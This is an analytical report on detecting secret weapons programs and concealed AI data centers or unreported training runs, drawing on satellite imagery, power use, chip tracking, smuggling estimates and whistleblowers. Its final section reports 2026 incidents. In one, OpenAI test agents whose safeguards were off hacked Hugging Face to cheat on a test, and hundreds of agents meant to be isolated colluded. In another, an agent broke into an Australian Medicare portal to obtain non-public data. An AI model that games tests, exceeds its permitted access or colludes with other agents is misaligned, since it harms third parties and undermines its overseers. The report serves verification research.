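The choice of cases causes the worst distortion. Six of the fourteen programs are in this history because something escaped from them: the Soviet bomb, the hydrogen bomb, Mayak, Dugway, the Greenland flights and Compound 19. All four public exposures by leaks come from those six. The other eight programs are included for comparison, and a leak did not come first in any of them.

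Accidents came first in none of the eight cases, but the true rate could still be as high as 37 percent. The National Academies also describe how the United States learned of the Chinese, Indian and Pakistani programs, and accidents play no part in those accounts either. Adding these three cases makes it zero out of eleven, which lowers the upper limit to 28 percent. For a hidden program about which nothing else is known, this is a better guide than the four in fourteen. But this sample is biased too, because ten of the eleven were nuclear weapons programs, which foreign intelligence services tried harder to find than almost anything else.

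The table omits programs that nobody has found. The National Academies' claim about every known case is partly circular, because a program that American intelligence missed completely might not be known. If another 14 programs remain hidden, as many as the table lists, then leaks have publicly exposed four of 28, or 14 percent, and all routes together have exposed half.

Baker gives two reasons to expect few undiscovered nuclear arsenals. A state that wants the bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, and a change of government often exposes old secrets. The first reason does not apply to germ weapons, which have been illegal since 1975 and no government boasts of. Biopreparat grew to dozens of sites, yet foreigners learned its real extent only when a director defected, so a smaller program without a defector might still be secret.

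The table could also be missing smaller nuclear efforts. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted 31 countries that had developed the capacity to make material for bombs, and only ten of them acquired weapons. Twenty-one of the 31 built at least one plant in secret, so the table covers well under half of the countries that hid such a plant.

Counting exposed programs understates how well inspections work, because the count leaves out programs that governments abandoned for fear of inspectors but can include any large accident. Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under full safeguards. Some governments may never have been tempted, but others presumably expected to be caught. Inspections also pushed cheaters toward undeclared sites, which intelligence agencies then got the credit for finding.

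Inspectors may deserve part of that credit. Bollfrass found that intelligence estimates tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, since inspectors make secret work harder to hide even if they check only declared plants. Miller (2017), in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that countries with nuclear power are more exposed to foreign intelligence and pressure. But Bollfrass also found that agencies were more likely to misjudge countries that produced nuclear energy. Both can be right, because a large civil industry gives outsiders more to watch but also provides innocent explanations for what they see.

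### The odds that an accident exposes a program

A simple model helps to separate the frequency of accidents from the chance that anyone traces them. Suppose that accidents happen at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and that outsiders notice each one and attribute it correctly with probability q. Exposures then happen at a rate of λq per year. The chance of getting through T years without one is exp(−λqT), so:

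chance of exposure within T years = 1 − exp(−λqT).

Mayak gives a rough value for λ. In the four decades before the Soviet Union admitted the Kyshtym accident, two known accidents, the explosion of 1957 and the dust storm of 1967, spread large amounts of radioactive material beyond the site. This count excludes waste the plant deliberately dumped in the river. Two accidents in forty years is 0.05 per year.

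The chance of attribution, q, was low in the Soviet Union. Material escaped at Kyshtym in 1957, Lake Karachay in 1967, Leningrad in 1975, Sverdlovsk in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1982 and 1986. Foreigners detected and traced the material themselves only in the 1986 accident, so q is about one in six. With so few cases, the interval runs from under 1 percent to 64 percent, and accidents that are still secret would lower the estimate. In all three American cases, by contrast, outsiders obtained the evidence. Attribution depends heavily on whether the material lands somewhere the government controls.

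| Chance of attribution, q | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 4 percent | 8 percent | 28 percent |
| 1 in 2 | 12 percent | 22 percent | 63 percent |
| Certain | 22 percent | 39 percent | 86 percent |

These figures assume Mayak's accident rate of 0.05 per year. At that rate, a program would have a better than even chance of staying secret for ten years, even if outsiders traced every accident. Early discovery would require either more frequent accidents or another means of detection.

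The model can take in the other routes as well. If informants, satellites and inspectors together expose programs at a rate of μ per year, the chance that a leak comes first is:

λq ÷ (λq + μ).

Outsiders first learned of a program through a leak in two of the fourteen cases, which would make μ, the rate of exposure by other routes, six times as large as λq, the rate of exposure by accidents. With the Mayak accident rate and a one-in-six chance (q) that an accident exposes the program, accidents alone would take 120 years on average to expose a program, and the other routes would take 20. Half of all programs would then come to light within about 12 years, compared with 83 years if accidents were the only route. Dimona stayed secret for about five years. The calculation combines figures from different countries and kinds of weapon, so it supports only rough comparisons.

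The rates are not constant, either. The National Academies expected an experienced state with money and time to build a very clean plant, and an inexperienced or hurried one to release much more. Accidents are therefore most likely in a crash program, such as Mayak in its first years, and a patient government could have a far lower λ. Better monitoring networks have raised q for radioactive material, but they don't help detect a program that releases none.

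The future value of μ is in dispute. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that detection has improved in bursts, usually after a failure such as Iraq, while the tools that help a state work in secret now improve continuously, including 3D printing, better simulation software and AI models that can substitute for scarce experts. In their simulations, detectors start with a score of 50 and would-be bomb builders with 20, and the builders can catch up if AI progresses fast. The starting scores illustrate the detectors' present lead and are not measurements, so the simulations cannot show when that lead would reverse. But if Allison and Herzog are right about the direction, future programs will stay hidden longer than the ones in the table did.

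## What a concealed data center gives off, and what can be seen

Fallout exposed secret weapons work because its composition revealed the process that produced it. A data center releases no comparable material. Nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat, and the heat from training an AI model is identical to the heat from streaming films. Someone who measures it can tell that the data center is running and roughly how much power it is using, but not what it is computing.

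How useful physical traces are depends on what the owner is hiding. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training. A government or company might keep a whole site secret, or leave a training run out of its reports on a known site. Physical traces can help to find a secret site, but they are nearly useless for detecting an unreported run because outsiders expect a known data center to be hot.

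A data center's closest equivalent to fallout would be information about its work, such as a trained model's files. Some information of this kind has escaped by accident since 2025. Without such an accident, outsiders have to rely on heat, electricity use, cooling equipment, construction, chip purchases and staff.

### The size of a large training run

AI developers measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into it. The number of chips a run needs is:

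chips = training compute ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × length of the run in seconds).

Suppose a developer wants to spend 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a yardstick. On paper an H100 can carry out nearly 10^15 operations a second. In a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips, so 4 × 10^14 is a reasonable figure for useful work. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

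10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, the figure used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements. Cooling and other equipment typically raise a building's total power by a factor of about 1.3, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the AI industry. The total is then 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or about 42 megawatts for the site.

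A large training run uses about a sixth as much power as a reactor making plutonium for ten bombs a year gives off as heat, and infrared satellites can see that reactor's heat. The training run also draws about 140 times as much power as a centrifuge plant that supplies a similar number of bombs. It is therefore hard to hide completely, but it is harder to identify than the reactor because plenty of ordinary industry uses as much power, while only a handful of places make plutonium.

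Runs of this size are no longer rare, either. Epoch AI's *Model counts* identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If the trend at the time of that analysis continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

### Heat, electricity and cooling

A satellite with an infrared camera can photograph a site's heat without anyone's permission. DataCentreNews UK describes images from the company SatVu that showed a cryptocurrency mine operating in Texas, with each pixel covering 3.5 meters.

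Heat is good evidence of whether a data center is running. In March 2026 the monitoring company SynMax surveyed a new data center campus at Vineland with a drone. One 50-megawatt building there had a reported startup date of October 2025 and a roof full of finished cooling equipment, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that the building was cold, so it was not yet operating. Heat is much weaker evidence of what kind of computing goes on inside, because cryptocurrency miners also fill buildings with chips that run day and night.

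Electricity use is visible mainly to the utility that supplies it. A data center's demand stays nearly flat around the clock, while offices and shops use much less at night. An investigator with the utility's records could pick out candidates this way, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals use power in much the same way. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. They also cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some of them drawing up to 500 megawatts. A foreign government would usually have no access to the utility's records, which cover only the power the utility supplies.

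Cooling equipment is the most useful sign to look for, because it usually sits outdoors and few buildings of the same size need so much of it. A data center with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and might fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. Its owner would normally install cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

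The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts recognize a large data center. Cooling towers appear as clusters of big circular fans, and backup generators as rows of thin rectangles close to the main hall. A huge building with loading docks around its edges and none of this equipment is probably a warehouse. Layouts vary. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the electrical substation may be indoors because of the heat.

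In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing industry, argued that such pictures reveal little about the number or type of chips inside. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that a camera cannot see through a roof, but thinks pictures are good enough for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI makes these estimates by measuring the cooling equipment, calculating how much heat it could remove, and dividing by the power each chip probably needs.

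The method fails for smaller sites. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container cooled by the kind of air conditioning that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

Data centers also give off sound and vibration, but only a nearby sensor can pick them up. Such a sensor could help confirm a suspicion about one building but not search a country. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data, but this traffic stays on the internal network. It would be very revealing if it left the building, but Koopmanschap and Barten describe the traffic on outside lines as modest and intermittent.

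### Construction, on land and under water

Construction can be easier to notice than operation because it takes a long time and happens in the open. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will take a few thousand construction workers around two years to build, on a plot larger than 450 soccer fields. Anyone who buys satellite pictures can follow such a project from month to month. The Federation of American Scientists followed a site in the Emirates this way and examined another in Memphis, Tennessee. It found that the pictures did not always match the companies' announcements.

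Abilene is an extreme case, though. Epoch AI estimates that it already has the computing capacity of about a million H100s, some thirty times what the 10^26 run needs. A site for 32,000 chips would be a much smaller project, and data centers below the largest sizes sometimes occupy existing buildings, which leaves less construction to see.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered whether a government could put a data center equivalent to 100,000 H100s on the seabed undetected. It would draw about 150 megawatts. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, slightly more than the worked example assumes. They calculated that in most open coastal water the surface warming would be too small to distinguish from natural variation.

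Sound would carry somewhat better. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating listening device might detect them from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so it would still be hard to attribute the sound to a data center.

Outsiders would have a better chance of detecting the site during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that such a site needs. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions.

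Repairs would create more chances to detect an underwater data center. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a 90-day run on 32,000 chips would be interrupted nearly 1,400 times. Many common faults require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable by hand, which is extremely awkward on the seabed. Teague and colleagues concluded that an underwater site is possible for a rich government that puts secrecy before cost, but less likely than a secret site on land.

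### How small a site satellites can find

The 10-megawatt figure that recurs in this debate comes from one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to identify data centers in satellite images of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

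The table applies the assumptions of the worked example to other amounts of training compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | Above 10 megawatts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.4 megawatts | No |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4 megawatts | No |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 42 megawatts | Yes |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 420 megawatts | Yes |

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed proposed AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. A training run just over either of the lower limits would fit in a site that Clymer's program would probably miss. This problem will probably get worse because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so an agreement would have to lower its limit to keep up.

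The test is weak evidence even for large sites. A program that found all 30 sites in a test, for example, could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent. If it also wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, it would produce a thousand false alarms for every million ordinary buildings, and someone would have to check them all. Intelligence agencies, however, have better images than the public and can combine them with other sources.

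Detection at 10 megawatts also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. The site in the worked example falls within this range.

Researchers who look for data centers by hand have concentrated on much bigger ones. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's catalog listed 96 AI data centers, whose computers could draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by power was an Amazon site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names satellite pictures, permits and company statements as its most useful sources.

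According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the catalog covered about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That share has probably changed, since the five sites with the most computing capacity now have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. The other 85 percent were missing because Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, not because they were secret. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the group's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. So a program like Clymer's could probably recognize a 42-megawatt site, but people may not have looked for one that small.

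### An unreported run at a known site

Outsiders can learn a lot about a data center without finding out what it does. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s, 237 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $9 billion. It also lists four types of Google chip that are probably inside. It names Google DeepMind as the user of the chips but marks this as "speculative".

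A run of 10^26 FLOP would be easy to overlook at the biggest sites. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s. Three percent of that capacity could complete the run in 90 days, and the whole site could finish in under three days if the work spread perfectly across all the chips. An extra 3 percent would not look unusual, because idle time and maintenance typically keep large AI data centers at an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, according to Epoch AI.

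Chemists could tell from the ruthenium detected in 2017 what type of reactor the fuel had come from and roughly when it had left the reactor. But no measurement of the warm air above Memphis could show whether the chips there had spent the week training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Checking for unreported runs therefore requires access to the site or its records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check it, and the owner must then show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run.

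This is much like an audit of nuclear material and has the same problem with margins of error. The 10^26 run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 2.9 percent of what Colossus 2 has available in 90 days. By the same calculation as for hidden uranium, inspectors would need to account for the site's chip time to within about 1.4 percent to have a 97.5 percent chance of noticing the run.

They could test the register by rerunning some of the declared work, but they would need computers that both sides trusted. Instruments inside the building could also help. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss power sensors, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and security features in the chips themselves. They expect that a determined government could get around all of these until engineers have developed them considerably further. Scher and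 Thiergart likewise think it would be difficult to tell what a chip is doing from its power use if a government were trying to disguise the work.

### Following the chips

AI chips are easier to track than buildings because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centers. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run across several sites, which would make the size of any single building less important.

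Tracking would work best for future chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten suppose that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

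A million chips is about 5 percent of the stock. Inspectors in South Africa could not account for about the same share of the country's uranium, and that amount was enough for one bomb. If each chip were equal to an H100, the million missing chips could together complete 31 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, although they are unlikely to be in one place.

#### Smuggled chips

The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the rules, gives companies a list of warning signs that a customer may be diverting chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3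 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. One starts from cases in indictments and news reports, in which the chips allegedly diverted or missing add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that total. In one, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it surveyed Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

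Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent has been detected, with a middle value of 25 percent. This is the weakest part of the estimate, since a detection rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent. Nobody has measured the true rate, so Epoch AI drew partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 and 33 percent.

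The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each is likely to have sold. It gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The agreement is reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, which is also fairly close. However, that figure is not independent of Epoch AI's dealer calculation, because both build on a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

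Public records show only a small part of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million over three years. The group considers these figures almost certainly too low.

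A smuggled chip is not necessarily in a secret data center. Reselling the chips is legal within China, and one dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time. The Chinese government may know where many of the smuggled chips are. The estimates mainly show how many chips can be diverted from a supply chain that a powerful government is trying to control.

### The people who know

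People exposed more of the Cold War weapons programs than accidents or inspections did, and once someone decides to talk, the news can travel any distance. A large AI project also needs people with rare skills. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and thinks only hundreds of them are critical to progress.

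A foreign intelligence service could notice if several of these people changed jobs and stopped publishing. The names of the Soviet scientists who went to study the land around Mayak disappeared from journals in this way. But researchers may become a less reliable sign. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research within several years. A project that employs fewer people has fewer who might talk.

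To encourage people to come forward, Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and cash rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. To follow up their reports, he suggests that international inspectors could interview researchers, search premises with a warrant, and demand to visit a suspected site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members request such visits, which the host cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. Baker and colleagues think governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews fairly quickly. They are unsure how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal or good at lying they are.

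### How much computing could stay hidden

Two groups that favor an international agreement have tried to guess how much computing would escape it. A post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that inspectors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, though it says nobody knows. The number should fall as chips wear out and inspectors keep looking.

The other estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. The estimate, quoted in a comment under the project's post *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China begins a competent effort a year before the agreement and that American enforcement is also competent. Under those assumptions, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent (an 80 percent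 interval) of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence.

The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is so large because the world has about 200 million by the start of 2029 in the scenario. According to a reply under the post, the median does not yet account for detection, so it is closer to what China could set aside than to what it could keep secret. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain, according to the post.

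Dividing each figure by the 32,000 chips of the worked example puts them on a common scale.

| What the estimate covers | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 9 to 50 |
| Chips that nobody can trace to an owner (Koopmanschap and Barten) | About 1 million | 31 |
| Chips that inspectors would miss under an agreement (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.3 to 16 |
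| Chips that China could divert before an agreement (*AI 2040*) | 1.5 million | 47 |

The right-hand column gives upper limits, because chips scattered among many owners cannot train a model together unless someone gathers or connects them. Adding up the rows would count some chips twice, since the chips without a known owner presumably include some of the smuggled ones.

Even so, public evidence cannot exclude a secret site with tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, which is enough for a 10^26 run. A site with several hundred thousand would be much harder to miss. Without access to a known data center, outsiders can say very little about whether anyone has used it for an unreported 10^26 run.

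Research on better algorithms can be done on an even smaller scale. Scher cites a study that found developers had produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Eight H100s and their cooling draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

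## Accidents that have exposed undisclosed AI work, 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, no accident had publicly exposed a secret AI data center or a training run that a developer had left out of its reports. Accidents had exposed smaller secrets, including an unreleased model at OpenAI and another at Anthropic. In Memphis, aerial photographs contradicted what the mayor had said about the gas turbines powering a data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Power companies and police have found thousands of hidden cryptocurrency mines, which are the nearest thing to a large sample of concealed computing.

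### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Over a weekend in July 2026, an intruder got into its servers, and the company's monitoring software detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions, but it did not know whose model had carried them out, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download.

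OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on the company's network on 19 July and, the next day, connected it with the break-in at Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and the models had attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

The admission revealed a model the public had not heard of. OpenAI named one of the two models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and described the other as an "even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, called the prototype "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also disclosed that in May and June the company had begun training several research models for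 internal use only.

Anyone who tracked OpenAI's progress by its public releases would have missed all of these models. But "comparable in scale" is too vague to show how much training compute the prototype took. It could mean the size of the finished model, and models of the same size can take very different amounts of compute to train.

More details came from an outside investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that for the test OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task on their own. Outsiders seldom learn how many agents a developer runs at once. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged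 more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates they could investigate, could remove non-public information from their report, and withheld some quantities as intellectual property. It did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. As with the American visits to Dimona in the 1960s, the host decided what the visitors could see. But OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out, and they wrote that they had noted any removal important to their conclusions.

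The disclosures also prompted other companies to come forward. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems too during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents had also broken into an Australian government website about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and nobody in Australia is known to have noticed. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request.

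On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived.

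The government had disclosed the breach by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The breach may have extended to three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

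Australia received OpenAI's email 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, but it knew for at least the last 29. It said in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

This was a confession by the rules used for the Cold War programs, because outsiders learned of the breach from the company responsible. It revealed that OpenAI had let an internal agent with reduced safeguards do research on the live internet. The size of the review also gave a rough idea of how much testing and training the company does.

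### Anthropic's unpublished files

On 26 March 2026, *Fortune* magazine told Anthropic that nearly 3,000 of its unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the company's web publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. After *Fortune* contacted it, Anthropic fixed the problem and blamed human error.

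One file was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), the draft warned that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, called it "the most capable we've built to date" and said that some customers were already trying it. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes a second version of the draft that calls the model Capybara, so the name was apparently still undecided.

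Customers testing Mythos already knew of it, and Anthropic had been preparing to announce it, so the leak affected only when the public found out. The leak revealed the model's name, what Anthropic thought it could do and how far testing had got. A few days later, the company also released the source code of Claude Code by mistake, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. The code exposed the workings of a product already on sale.

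*Fortune* pointed out that AI coding tools make such files much easier to find because they can search a large collection for patterns a person might miss. Medvedev and the Oak Ridge ecologists had to find and compare more than a hundred Soviet papers themselves. Software could now do much of that work, although a company can use the same tools to find its own exposed files first.

### The turbines in Memphis

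xAI's first large data center, Colossus 1, was a secret from most of Memphis until its announcement in June 2024. NPR (2024) reports that the mayor, the chamber of commerce and the utilities knew beforehand, but members of the city council found out the night before or on the day. The company had no duty to consult the public, according to ProPublica, and because it had not sought tax incentives, elected officials did not have to review the project.

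Residents soon noticed gas turbines at the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposes the turbines, asked the county health department on 1 August 2024 for any permits it had on file, according to the group's timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines, but on 9 April the law center released aerial photographs showing 35.

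The mayor, Paul Young, replied that "there are 35, but there are only 15 that are on". The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025) says he was repeating what xAI had told him. The law center then sent up a thermal camera, which showed 33 of the 35 giving off significant heat. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that xAI, Young and the health department did not respond to requests for comment.

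The law center was campaigning against xAI's permit, but its pictures were good evidence. A turbine in storage would not be hot, so at least 18 more turbines were running or had recently run than the mayor had said. The pictures came from one flight, so they cannot show how often the turbines ran, and xAI could have started more of them after the mayor spoke.

At a hearing on 25 April, an xAI executive read a statement estimating that the city would soon receive more than $100 million in tax revenue from the data center (Fortune, 2025). E&E News' *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* reports that the company's environmental consultant argued elsewhere that the turbines were temporary and needed no federal permits for their emissions. That argument did not cover how many turbines were running.

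#### How much computing the extra turbines could power

E&E News reported that the turbines together could supply 280,000 homes. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so this is roughly 340 megawatts, or nearly 10 megawatts per turbine if the figure covers all 35. The 18 extra turbines could then supply:

18 × 9.6 megawatts ≈ 170 megawatts.

At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 130,000 H100s, or four simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The true figure was probably lower, since turbines often run below full power and a site needs spares. xAI had publicly advertised the data center as the world's largest supercomputer. The pictures exposed an understated power supply at a known site, but they do not show that xAI understated its computing capacity.

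The turbines' exhaust was the closest equivalent to fallout. The law center's timeline mentions a study using NASA data that found a 3 percent rise in nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, after xAI arrived. Cars, refineries and ordinary power stations emit it too, so someone who didn't already know about the turbines would have had trouble tracing the gas to them.

#### Noise across the state line

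xAI also put turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. According to the law center, the first public sign that they were running without permits came in November 2025, when neighbors complained about the noise. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* later published thermal drone footage of the turbines. In January 2026 xAI applied for a permit to run 41 there.

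The two discoveries fall into different categories in the earlier count. The Memphis pictures are surveillance, like a satellite's view of a reactor, because they came from people who flew over the site with cameras. The Southaven noise is a leak because it reached people who simply lived next door.

### Hidden cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency miners run computers day and night to earn digital money, and some steal the electricity. Malaysia's national power company, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025. The energy ministry gave parliament this figure and put the losses at 4.57 billion ringgit (more than $1 billion), Eng reports in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*.

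To find bitcoin miners who steal electricity in Malaysia, drones search for hot buildings and police carry sensors that detect irregular power use (Weeks, Chan and Ismail, *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid*). Residents sometimes report strange bird noises, which turn out to be recordings that miners play to cover the sound of their machines.

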